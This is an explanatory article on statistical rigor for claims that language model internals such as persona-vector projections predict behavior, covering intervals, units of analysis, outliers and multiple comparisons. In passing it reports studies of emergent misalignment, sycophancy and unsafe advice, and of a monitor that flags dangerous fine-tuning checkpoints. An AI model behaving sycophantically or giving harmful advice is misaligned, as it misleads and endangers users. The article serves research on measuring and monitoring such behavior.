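# Statistical standards for correlational claims about language model internals and behavior

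## What does it mean to say that a model's internals predict its behavior?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's billions of numerical parameters, but nobody can read off from them how the model will respond to a given prompt. Developers mostly find out by running the model, which is slow and covers only the prompts somebody thought to try. Researchers therefore look for quantities they can measure inside a model, or before training it, that vary with how the model later behaves. As evidence, they usually offer a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of measurements move together. Whether a high correlation justifies the word "predict" depends on what the researchers measured, what they counted as one observation, and whether they checked new cases.

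### Activations, trait directions and projections

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. After each layer, the model has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Much research on model internals relies on the observation that some concepts roughly correspond to directions in that space.

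A trait is a behavioral tendency of a model, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Researchers define each trait with a written description and a scoring rubric. To find a trait direction, they usually take the model's average activations when it shows the trait and subtract its average activations when it does not. Many papers call the result a persona vector.

The projection is the number that says how far an activation lies along such a direction:

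$$s = h \cdot d$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $d$ is the trait direction scaled to length 1, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In two dimensions instead of thousands, if $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, the activation $(3, 4)$ has a projection of $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$. The activation $(4, -3)$ has the same length, but its projection is 0.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to models during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations at the last token of each prompt. They projected that average onto seven trait directions and subtracted the projections measured before fine-tuning. The resulting seven numbers measure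 how far the average activation has moved along each trait direction.

### How researchers find a direction and test it

Getting a usable direction takes more work than the formula suggests. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, wanted to know how early in training such directions appear. They worked with OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish many checkpoints from its run. (A run is one complete training of a model, from one starting point with one random seed; a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved along the way.)

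Moskvoretskii and colleagues began with contrasting prompts about a character named Alex, who is described as either meaning to cause harm or having a strong ethical compass. They used a character because a model in pretraining, the long first phase on general text, has not yet learned to follow instructions, so telling it to be evil would achieve little. After the description, the model continues an unfinished sentence, for example about Alex finding a neighbor's lost wallet. Twenty such sentences, each combined with five phrasings of the description, give 100 prompts per trait.

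Many continuations are incoherent or don't fit the intended character, so the researchers filtered them with an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's responses against a rubric. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each continuation separately for coherence and for fit with the character, both from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only continuations that scored above 50 on both scales.

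Then comes the subtraction. For each remaining continuation the researchers averaged the activations over the generated tokens at one layer (layer 16 or 20, depending on the trait), and computed

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

where $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the mean over continuations that show the trait and $\bar{h}^{-}$ the mean over continuations that show its opposite. The recipe works for almost any trait that one can describe in words. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used the same difference of means for 53 traits in two models, where earlier inventories had been small and narrow.

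For the test, Moskvoretskii and colleagues wrote 20 new prompts that don't describe Alex's character. They sampled ten continuations of each prompt from the unmodified model and ten more while steering it, which means adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations as the model generates text. The trait score is the judge's rating of a response, or the average rating over a set of responses. If steering raises the trait score, the direction affects behavior.

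The study followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of a single OLMo-3 run, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, though the one for humor stayed weak. Repeating the analysis on 15 checkpoints of another open model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results. The steering effect was 3 to 10 times as large as the effect of random directions of the same length, or of directions computed after shuffling the labels "trait" and "opposite". Two people who checked the judge agreed with it 91 percent of the time, but they checked only easy pairs, where the judge had scored one continuation below 20 and the other above 70. The evidence that these directions affect the model's output is good, but it comes from only four traits and two training runs, and checkpoints from the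 same run are not independent samples.

### Correlation, confidence interval and p-value

A steering test involves no correlation. Calculating a correlation requires pairs of numbers, such as a projection and a trait score for each of several models. Suppose someone fine-tunes five copies of a model, each on a different dataset. The copies have projections of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the sycophancy direction, and average sycophancy scores of 20, 10, 40, 30 and 50, respectively.

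The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs come to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

For the five datasets, this is $80 / \sqrt{10 \times 1000} = 0.8$. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, where the smallest value becomes 1, the next smallest 2, and so on. It measures how similarly the two quantities rank the datasets, and here it is also 0.8.

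The Pearson and Spearman correlations can diverge when one point lies far from the rest. If the fifth dataset had a projection of 20 and a score of 90, the Pearson correlation would rise to 0.95, while the Spearman correlation would stay at 0.8 because the order would not change. Without that dataset, both would fall to 0.6. One large change also raises the Pearson correlation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which compares predicted with measured changes in traits between successive checkpoints. The correlation is 0.9993 with that change, which came early in training, and 0.897 without it. The predictions still agree with the measurements when it is left out, since the slope of the fitted line stays close to 1.

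A 95 percent confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true correlation. Across many valid applications of the method, 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95 percent refers to how often this happens over many intervals, not to the probability that any single interval contains the true value. For the original five datasets, the standard textbook method gives an interval from −0.28 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with both no correlation and a near-perfect one.

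A p-value is calculated by assuming that there is no relationship. There are 120 ways to match five scores to five projections, and 16 of them give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.8, so the p-value is 16/120, or 0.13. Because the calculation already assumes no relationship, 0.13 is not the probability that the relationship is absent, though people often read it that way. Greenland and colleagues define the p-value as the probability of a result at least this extreme if every assumption behind the calculation were true. One of those assumptions is usually that the observations are independent. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) relates how likely a model is to name a given animal before fine-tuning to how much that likelihood then fluctuates, and finds a correlation of 0.87 over 60 points with a p-value of about $10^{-19}$. That p-value assumes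 the 60 points are independent, and it is too small if some of them share a source of variation.

### What counts as one observation

The unit of analysis is whatever a calculation treats as one independent observation. *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* (Parsons, Teare and Sitch, 2018) gives the example of a laboratory that takes one blood sample from each patient and repeats the same test on each sample several times. The repeats show how precise the test is, but they add no useful information about how patients differ from one another. Similarly, 200 responses from each of the five fine-tuned copies give 1,000 trait scores but only five datasets. Statisticians call it pseudo-replication when a researcher treats related observations as independent.

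Several units are often available. For example, a study might fine-tune three models on three datasets each, giving nine runs. It might then save ten checkpoints per run, collect 100 responses from each checkpoint, and measure six traits.

| One point is | Number of points | Question that the correlation addresses |
|---|---|---|
| a response | 100 per checkpoint | Within one model, do responses with a larger projection show more of the trait? |
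| a checkpoint | 10 per run | Do projection and trait score rise and fall together as training goes on? |
| a dataset | 3 | Do the datasets that move the projection furthest also produce most of the trait? |
| a model | 3 | Do the models with the largest projections show most of the trait? |
| a pair of traits | 15 | Do traits with similar directions also rise and fall together in behavior? |

The answers can differ even in sign. Suppose that after fine-tuning on the three datasets, model A has projections of 1, 2 and 3 and trait scores of 60, 70 and 80. Model B has projections of 5, 6 and 7 with scores of 40, 50 and 60, and model C has projections of 9, 10 and 11 with scores of 20, 30 and 40. The correlation across datasets, after averaging over models, is +1. The correlation across models, after averaging over datasets, is −1. Pooling all nine runs gives −0.76. Somebody choosing training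 data for model A needs the correlation across datasets. The pooled correlation would wrongly suggest to them that datasets producing higher projections lead to lower trait scores.

The numbers are simpler than real ones, but the mechanism is realistic. Nghiem and colleagues studied four models whose typical activation size before fine-tuning varied by a factor of about 80. A raw projection of 5 can be large in one model and negligible in another, so they divided each projection by the model's typical activation size before comparing models.

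A small set of traits produces many pairs, but those pairs are not independent data points. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, pushed a model toward one of 24 traits at a time and measured what happened to the others, which gives 552 ordered pairs per model. Across those pairs, the side effects of fine-tuning in one model had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the side effects in the other models. However, each trait appears in dozens of pairs, and the researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model once, so a fluke in a single run affects 23 points. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, did similar work with steering and 67 behaviors. A full grid of that size has 4,422 ordered pairs drawn from only 67 behaviors.

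### Association, prediction and cause

Even when the unit is right and the correlation is solid, researchers may draw three different conclusions from it. They may say that two quantities are associated, meaning that they vary together in the data at hand. They may say that one predicts the other, meaning that a rule fitted to some cases also works well on cases not used to fit it. Or they may say that one causes the other, meaning that changing the first would change the second.

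An association can be strong in the models used to estimate it and still predict a new model's behavior less well. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on harmful or sycophantic advice about one topic and measured how often the same behavior appeared on other topics. They fitted straight lines, on a transformed scale, to all five models together, and in all 14 main comparisons the line accounted for at least 90 percent of the variance ($R^2 \geq 0.9$). When they left out one model at a time and predicted its results from the rest, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy, almost no loss, but 0.67 for unsafe advice. One reason is that the slopes differ between models. After training on advice about extreme sports, the slope for unsafe medical advice was 0.16 in one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other four. The study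 relates behavior to behavior and doesn't measure internals, but the same check applies to predictions from internals.

A model's internals can also predict a behavior without causing it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If activations at some layer differ between prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers, a researcher can conclude that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer produces refusal, since an earlier layer could encode something else that affects both. If replacing the activations changes refusals, that is evidence of a causal effect under the conditions of the test. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect carries over to new kinds of prompts.

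*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the direction that best detects a concept with the direction that best changes the model's behavior for a given side effect on unrelated text. It tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering direction was, as expected, closer to the plain difference of means than the best detecting direction was. The best detector gives less weight to directions along which texts of the same kind vary a lot, which helps to tell two classes apart but has little to do with what changes the output. A direction may even be readable and have no effect on the output, a possibility that *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls "epiphenomenal".

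When Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered OLMo-3 toward evil by adding a vector half as long as a typical activation, the evil score went up. This is causal evidence about a large intervention. It doesn't show whether the differences that arise between models or checkpoints in ordinary training also track differences in behavior. Establishing that requires measuring those differences.

### Monitoring training and screening data

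Prediction is enough for many practical purposes. One example is detecting emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Questioning every checkpoint at length is slow, so a quicker warning based on the model's internals would help. Nghiem and colleagues fitted such a warning to their seven projections and tried it on 468 checkpoints from 36 new runs. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms among the 251 safe ones. The interval for the 1.8 percent miss rate was 0.4 to 3.6 percent, calculated by resampling whole runs instead of single checkpoints (a cluster bootstrap). In the 24 runs that turned dangerous, the alarm came before the bad behavior in only four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Developers can use the warning to choose which checkpoints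 to test, but it does not identify what went wrong.

Screening data before any training would be better still, but it is harder. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over a dataset, added that average to the model's activations without fine-tuning it, and recorded how its answers changed. For one dataset, they predicted that the model would name the panda as its favorite animal 25.8 percent of the time; after fine-tuning, it did so 30.0 percent of the time. For another, they predicted that it would name New York City as its favorite place 83.0 percent of the time, but after fine-tuning the figure was 3.4 percent. They chose the strength of the addition by picking the best result, which partly explains why the panda prediction was close.

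Those results show how little can be learned from a correlation alone. The same table has two more datasets. For Ronald Reagan, the predicted rate was 22.0 percent and the actual rate was 98.4 percent. For the UK, the rates were 13.0 and 11.2 percent. Across the four datasets, predicted and actual rates have a Pearson correlation of −0.43. The correlation between predicted and actual changes from the rates before fine-tuning is +0.79, even though the New York City rate was predicted to rise by 7 points and fell by 72. A developer who saw only the +0.79 might well trust the method with the next dataset.

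A correlation between a model's internals and its behavior can mislead in at least eight ways:

- With a handful of traits or datasets, chance alone can easily produce a high value.
- A researcher who tries many layers, traits and scoring rules and reports the best combination will tend to find a high value even where no relationship exists.
- A correlation of 0.8 means little if a random direction, or something as crude as the amount of training, does just as well.
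- Random errors in a judge's scores usually pull a correlation toward zero and can hide a real relationship.
- When the same judge helps to build the trait direction and also scores the behavior, its quirks can enter both measurements and push the correlation up.
- Neighboring checkpoints resemble each other, so a hundred of them from one run carry much less information than a hundred separate runs.
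- Two quantities that both drift steadily during training will correlate whether or not they have anything to do with each other.
- A relationship that holds for the traits, datasets and models in a study may fail for the next one.

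## How much can a correlation across a few traits or datasets show?

Fine-tuning a model and scoring its behavior takes time and money, so studies that compare datasets usually have few of them. Even *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a broad benchmark for emergent misalignment, uses only 13 fine-tuning datasets on eight models. A correlation across eight or 13 points can be very high and still be an imprecise estimate of the true correlation. It also depends on which datasets the researchers chose.

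### The confidence interval of a correlation

Suppose that $n$ independent pairs come from a joint normal distribution (both quantities are bell-shaped and the relationship between them is linear) with a true correlation of $\rho$. The correlation $r$ in the sample then varies around $\rho$ with a standard deviation of roughly

$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This spread shrinks as $\rho$ approaches 1. It is also lopsided, because $r$ can fall a long way below 0.9 but cannot rise above 1. A symmetric interval around $r$ therefore works badly for high correlations.

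The statistician Ronald Fisher solved this by moving to a scale on which the spread no longer depends on $\rho$. A function $f$ stretches small differences near $\rho$ by a factor of $f'(\rho)$, so on the new scale the standard deviation is about $f'(\rho)(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{n}$. This is constant if $f'(\rho) = 1/(1-\rho^2)$, and the function with that derivative is

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

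More exactly, $z$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. The 95 percent interval on this scale is $z \pm 1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and $r = (e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$ converts its endpoints back to correlations.

For $r = 0.90$, $z$ is 1.472. With eight datasets the margin is $1.96/\sqrt{5} = 0.877$, so the interval runs from 0.596 to 2.349 for $z$ and from 0.53 to 0.98 for the correlation. A straight line might therefore account for less than a third of the variance in the trait scores or for nearly all of it.

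| Number of datasets | 95% interval around $r = 0.90$ | Smallest $r$ that reaches $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.20 |

The last column comes from the standard two-sided test, which compares $r\sqrt{n-2}/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ with a $t$ distribution. With four datasets, a test that shuffles the scores cannot reach 0.05. The scores have only 24 possible orders, and two of them (perfect agreement and perfect reversal) are equally extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/24, or 0.083.

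Some researchers set a minimum sample size in advance. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which correlates AI benchmarks with each other, kept only benchmarks that shared more than 100 models with every other benchmark, so that each correlation had a standard error below about 0.1. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) treats a correlation over fewer than 20 shared models as inconclusive. This includes its one negative correlation between benchmarks, which was computed from 11 models.

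*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* reports the correlation of 0.87 over 60 points discussed earlier, and a correlation of 0.83 over 40 points in another experiment. If those 40 points are independent, Fisher's 95% interval for the second correlation is 0.70 to 0.91. The slope of the fitted line was 0.074 in the 40-point experiment and only 0.014 in the 60-point experiment, so the higher correlation went with a much smaller effect.

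### Why significant results from small samples are too large

Suppose the true correlation between a projection and a trait score is 0.4, and many teams study it with eight datasets each. About one team in six will find a correlation of at least 0.71, the threshold for significance with eight datasets. If only those teams publish, the positive correlations in the literature will average about 0.8, twice the true value, even if every team analyzed its data correctly. With 100 datasets per team, about 99 percent of the results would be significant, and the published average would stay close to 0.4.

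The best-documented case comes from brain research, where for years scientists scanned a few dozen people and looked for brain features that correlated with a trait such as cognitive ability. The median brain-imaging study had about 25 participants. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach by repeatedly drawing samples of that size from three datasets covering about 50,000 people. The 99 percent interval for a single association was $r \pm 0.52$, close to the 0.50 that Fisher's formula gives for a correlation near zero. Two samples of 25 could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same association.

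In a sample of 3,928 children, the median absolute correlation was 0.01, and the largest correlation that held up in separate data was 0.16. Smaller studies had reported values above 0.2, which a sample of 25 can easily produce by chance. Even a thousand participants were too few, because half of the significant associations at that sample size were at least double their true size. Marek and colleagues also tried to replicate significant associations in a second sample of the same size. About 5 percent of attempts succeeded with fewer than 500 people per sample, and 25 percent with nearly 2,000.

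A stricter significance threshold leaves estimates that are more exaggerated on average, because only the most inflated ones pass it. Correcting for a search over many layers or traits therefore reduces false findings but leaves the reported correlations too large.

Correlations inside language models may be less inflated. If the true correlation is 0.9, about 93 percent of studies with eight datasets will get a significant result, so leaving the others unpublished barely changes the average. But a single published value of 0.9 from eight datasets could reflect either a true correlation that strong or a weaker one inflated by selective publication.

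### How the choice of datasets sets the correlation

Even with unlimited data, a correlation depends on how widely the cases vary. Let the trait score be a straight-line function of the projection plus noise, with slope $b$. If $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the projections and $\sigma_e$ that of the noise, then

$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma_x}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

When $b\sigma_x$ is half of $\sigma_e$, the correlation is 0.45. If researchers choose datasets whose projections have three times the standard deviation, the correlation rises to 0.83. The slope and noise are unchanged, and predictions for individual datasets are no more accurate.

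Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* by drawing samples from a large British health study and relating gray matter volume to age. Samples made up mostly of young and old people gave a standardized effect 60 percent larger than samples with a bell-shaped spread of ages. Detecting the association reliably took fewer than 100 people with the first kind of sample and about 200 with the second. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend wide sampling, which is good advice for finding out whether a relationship exists, but the resulting correlation doesn't apply to a population with less variation.

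Studies of fine-tuning often sample a wide range too, because researchers write some of the datasets to make a model misbehave. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 32 datasets. Ten contain answers written to show a particular failure, such as sycophancy. Six contain ordinary questions and answers, and 16 are samples of two real training collections in which the researchers replaced between 0 and 50 percent of the material with bad examples. A language model read each dataset and rated how coherently it pushed toward each kind of failure. A dataset's highest rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged after fine-tuning. The graded mixtures fill in the middle of the range, which is better than comparing only the extremes. But a developer choosing between two unaltered datasets faces a narrower range, in which the correlation is likely to be lower.

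Comparing a narrower range of models can weaken a correlation or reverse its sign. In *The Price of Intelligence*, accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.21 with models' estimated capability, because the models tested were all of similar ability. In *BenchScope* (2026), scores on a mathematics test and a test of multistep reasoning had a correlation of about +0.5 across models of very different sizes, since larger models do better on both, but the correlation was −0.68 among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

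### One or two datasets can supply the whole correlation

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on seven ordinary datasets. The projections on the sycophancy direction are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the respective sycophancy scores are 10, 14, 8, 12, 16, 10 and 14. The correlation is exactly zero. The team then adds an eighth dataset, full of flattery, which gives a projection of 10 and a score of 60. Across all eight, the correlation is 0.95, with a p-value of about 0.0002 and a Fisher interval from 0.76 to 0.99. The interval is narrow because the formula assumes a joint normal distribution, an assumption clearly violated by seven clustered points and one far away.

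Now let the team replace the ordinary dataset at (2, 12) with a second flattering one, at (8, 50). The usual remedies give different answers in the two cases:

| | Seven ordinary datasets, one flattering | Six ordinary datasets, two flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Lowest Pearson correlation after leaving one dataset out | 0.00 | 0.92 |
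| Bootstrap resamples with no flattering dataset | 34% | 10% |
| Pearson correlation among ordinary datasets only | 0.00 | 0.00 |

**Spearman correlation.** Ranking limits the influence of a distant point but doesn't remove it, as the 0.60 shows. Reporting both Pearson and Spearman correlations is still an easy check. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports both for four tests, and the largest gap is between a Pearson correlation of 0.91 and a Spearman correlation of 0.84. The Spearman value is more relevant there because the study aims to rank models.

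A leave-one-out check recalculates the correlation without each dataset in turn, which shows whether it depends on a single dataset. The check fails when two datasets each produce the correlation, because one of them always remains. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) applied the check to 14 models, relating their size to how often their errors are severe. The correlation kept its sign and stayed significant every time, and the weakest result (p = 0.026) came from removing the largest model. The correlation therefore doesn't depend on any single model, which is all the check can show. In *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can foresee the effects of changes at companies, the ranking of 12 models on the benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real cases. Leaving out two cases, both from American banks, reduced it to 0.73. To find this drop, the researchers had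 to remove both cases together, and to remove cases instead of models.

The percentile bootstrap draws $n$ datasets at random from the original $n$, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. The method doesn't require a normal distribution. In the first example, a third of the samples omit the flattering dataset, and among those the correlation is negative as often as positive, so the interval extends below zero. The interval also extends below zero in the second example. With three flattering datasets out of eight, however, only 2 percent of samples would omit all three, too few to bring the lower end below zero.

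Small samples create other problems for the bootstrap. A draw of eight contains, on average, just over five different datasets, so each resampled correlation is based on very few distinct points. In *RehearsalBench*, the upper end of the interval is 0.92, the same as the estimate, because resampling could hardly raise a correlation already near its maximum. The intervals can also be very wide. *CrossMean* (2026), a study of merging several fine-tuned models into one, reports a rank correlation of −0.72 over 25 sets of tasks, with an interval from −0.91 to −0.40. For 15 sets, the correlation is −0.68, with an interval from −0.95 to −0.17.

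What an interval measures also depends on what the researchers resample. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* resamples test questions, so its intervals show how precisely it measured its 13 datasets, but not how much the results would change with 13 different ones.

None of these methods replaces the last row of the table. A study that includes datasets built to produce extreme behavior should also report the correlation among the ordinary ones. In the example, the full correlation supports the true and possibly useful claim that flattering datasets differ from ordinary ones, but it doesn't help in choosing among ordinary datasets.

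### A study with 17 and with 70 observations

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, October 2026) allows a direct comparison between a small and a larger sample. Mehri and Schütze studied which of the facts a model knows it can build on when it learns something new. Their unit of analysis is a relation, such as the one between places and continents. They labeled each continent with a random animal, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. Then they fine-tuned the model to connect some places with the animals, without explaining the rule, and tested it on other places. A model that has learned to answer "crab" for Paris might also answer "crab" for Munich. The relation's generalization score is the share of correct answers on the new places, averaged so that each label counts equally.

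The predictor comes from the model before fine-tuning. For each place, a probe (here a simple linear classifier) fitted to other places predicts the continent from the model's activations at the place's name. The probes' accuracy, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common continent, measures how linearly readable the relation is.

Across 70 relations, readability and generalization had a Pearson correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. The correlations fell to between 0.70 and 0.82 when adjusted jointly for how well the model recalled the original facts, the numbers of answers and training subjects, and how often the subjects occur in pretraining text. For 17 of the relations, Mehri and Schütze repeated the fine-tuning three times on ten of the models, each time with a new random assignment of labels and a new random seed. The table gives each correlation and its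 distance from the farther end of its 95 percent bootstrap interval.

| Model | 17 relations, three repeats | 70 relations |
|---|---|---|
| G9v3-3B | 0.93 ± 0.07, 0.95 ± 0.05, 0.89 ± 0.13 | 0.92 ± 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.87 ± 0.15, 0.86 ± 0.19, 0.86 ± 0.17 | 0.90 ± 0.06 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 0.85 ± 0.21, 0.85 ± 0.23, 0.78 ± 0.26 | 0.87 ± 0.09 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B-Base | 0.87 ± 0.11, 0.86 ± 0.14, 0.85 ± 0.11 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
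| MiniCPM5-2B-Base | 0.92 ± 0.06, 0.92 ± 0.07, 0.93 ± 0.07 | 0.92 ± 0.04 |
| Nanbeige4-3B-Base | 0.85 ± 0.15, 0.86 ± 0.13, 0.92 ± 0.07 | 0.90 ± 0.07 |
| OLMo-3-1025-7B | 0.86 ± 0.17, 0.82 ± 0.18, 0.82 ± 0.17 | 0.89 ± 0.07 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.81 ± 0.20, 0.81 ± 0.21, 0.84 ± 0.20 | 0.88 ± 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.87 ± 0.14, 0.87 ± 0.13, 0.83 ± 0.17 | 0.90 ± 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.84 ± 0.21, 0.84 ± 0.19, 0.84 ± 0.17 | 0.87 ± 0.07 |

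The three repeats never differ by more than 0.07 within a model, yet the intervals reach ± 0.26. The repeats show only the small amount of noise from labels and seeds, while the intervals estimate how much the correlation would change with different relations. Averaging generalization over the three runs left the interval for Phi-4-mini-instruct at ± 0.20. Also averaging the correlations over all ten models left ± 0.12, because every model was tested on the same relations. Increasing the number of relations from 17 to 70 narrowed the intervals. On MiniCPM5-2B-Base, the only model with three repeats on all 70, the correlations were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92, each ± 0.04.

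The intervals for 17 relations may even be too narrow. Fisher's formula gives a wider interval for every model in the first repeat, for example ± 0.13 instead of ± 0.06 for MiniCPM5-2B-Base. With 70 relations, the two methods nearly agree for that model (± 0.05 and ± 0.04). For Spearman correlations across the 17 relations, the bootstrap intervals are much wider, up to ± 0.39. With only 17 relations, the width of the interval depends noticeably on the method, so all of these intervals are approximate.

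The correlations from 17 relations are, on average, no higher than those from 70, as one would expect when the true correlation is large and the researchers report every result, significant or not.

### When a few observations are enough

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied to Marek and colleagues in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (BWAS are brain-wide association studies). They agreed that correlations with single brain features need large samples. But they argued that the sample size needed depends mainly on the true effect size, and that models combining many brain features predict behavior better than any single feature does. In a high-quality dataset, 75 to 500 people were enough to get replicable results for five of six measures.

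That result depended on cross-validation, which tests the model only on people whose data were not used to fit it. Without it, predictions correlated with outcomes at around 0.5 even after the researchers had shuffled the outcomes. Spisak and colleagues also caution against generalizing from one unusually good dataset and a few measures.

Marek and colleagues exempt studies that change something in the brain, or that follow the same person over time, because their effects are often larger. Fine-tuning one model on different datasets is a similar kind of change, and researchers can repeat it under nearly identical conditions. A true correlation of 0.9 is therefore plausible for language models, unlike for brain scans.

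A few observations are enough if the effect is large, the observations are independent, and the researchers fixed the direction, layer and scoring rule before they saw the outcomes. The datasets must also vary about as much as the ones to which people will apply the result. Evidence that the effect is large should come from outside the small sample, because chance and selection can produce an equally large correlation.

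A small sample is much better for detecting a correlation than for estimating its size. If the true correlation is 0.9, seven datasets give a better than 80 percent chance of a significant result. But a team that observes 0.90 needs 31 datasets for the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval to reach 0.80. Weaker correlations also take more data to detect. The same 80 percent chance requires about 47 datasets for a true correlation of 0.4 and about 300 for 0.16, the largest replicated value in the brain data.

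## How many comparisons lie behind the reported correlation?

The calculations so far assume that researchers chose one trait direction, one layer and one scoring rule before seeing any results. But researchers often try several combinations and report whichever works best, which makes a high correlation more likely to arise by chance.

### Counting the choices

A researcher correlating projections with trait scores has to choose a layer and a token position, such as the last token of the prompt or an average over the response. The researcher also chooses the traits, the prompts, the judge and its cutoff, and whether to use Pearson or Spearman. Steering experiments add a choice of steering strength. With 32 layers, two token positions, two judges and two correlation measures, a single trait already has 256 possible correlations.

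Researchers choose the layer in different ways. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose it based on earlier findings about where steering works best and used the same layer for all checkpoints. *Persona Matters* (2026), which steers models that write and grade short answers, uses one layer about halfway through each model for every trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses layer 20 of 28 because it "produced stable and interpretable effects", which suggests the researchers looked at the effects before choosing.

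*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares the similarities among 385 traits in a model's activations with those in human data. The researchers calculated the correlation at every layer for three prompting methods and made the method with the highest value their main one. This search can't explain their correlation of 0.76, because chance correlations are tiny with 385 traits. The same search would be a serious concern if the correlation were calculated across only eight datasets.

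The count includes analyses that the paper doesn't report. If a team tries 32 layers and mentions only layer 20, it still had 32 chances to find a correlation by luck. The team may not remember how many it tried. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between plotting and testing their data for months, until they lose track of which came first. Even a team that runs only one test has made many comparisons if it picked the layer after seeing a plot of all of them. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises choosing one primary metric before the experiment and reporting all secondary metrics, including the unfavorable ones.

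### What chance produces in 224 tests

Suppose a team measures seven traits at 32 layers and tests each of the 224 correlations at the usual threshold of $p = 0.05$. Even if none of the true correlations differ from zero, the team should expect $224 \times 0.05 = 11.2$ significant results. If the tests were also independent, the chance of getting none would be $0.95^{224}$, or about 1 in 100,000. Under the same assumptions, if each correlation were computed across eight datasets, the largest of the 224 would exceed 0.89 in absolute value half the time.

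Tests at neighboring layers are not independent, because each layer makes only a modest change to the activations it receives. In the extreme case, all 32 layers would give identical projections, and there would effectively be only seven tests. The chance of at least one false finding would then be 30 percent, but any false finding would appear at all 32 layers. Counting each layer separately, the average number of false findings would still be 11.2. A trait that correlates with behavior at 20 layers in a row is therefore weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be, since one coincidence can produce all 20.

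The best-known warning about such searches is a brain scan of a dead salmon. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed the salmon photographs of people in emotional situations and found voxels that appeared active. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so even a strict threshold of $p = 0.001$ would give about 130 false positives if there were no real effect in any voxel. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active regions remained, as Science News reported in *Trawling the brain*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks with random parameters.

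### Testing the largest correlation
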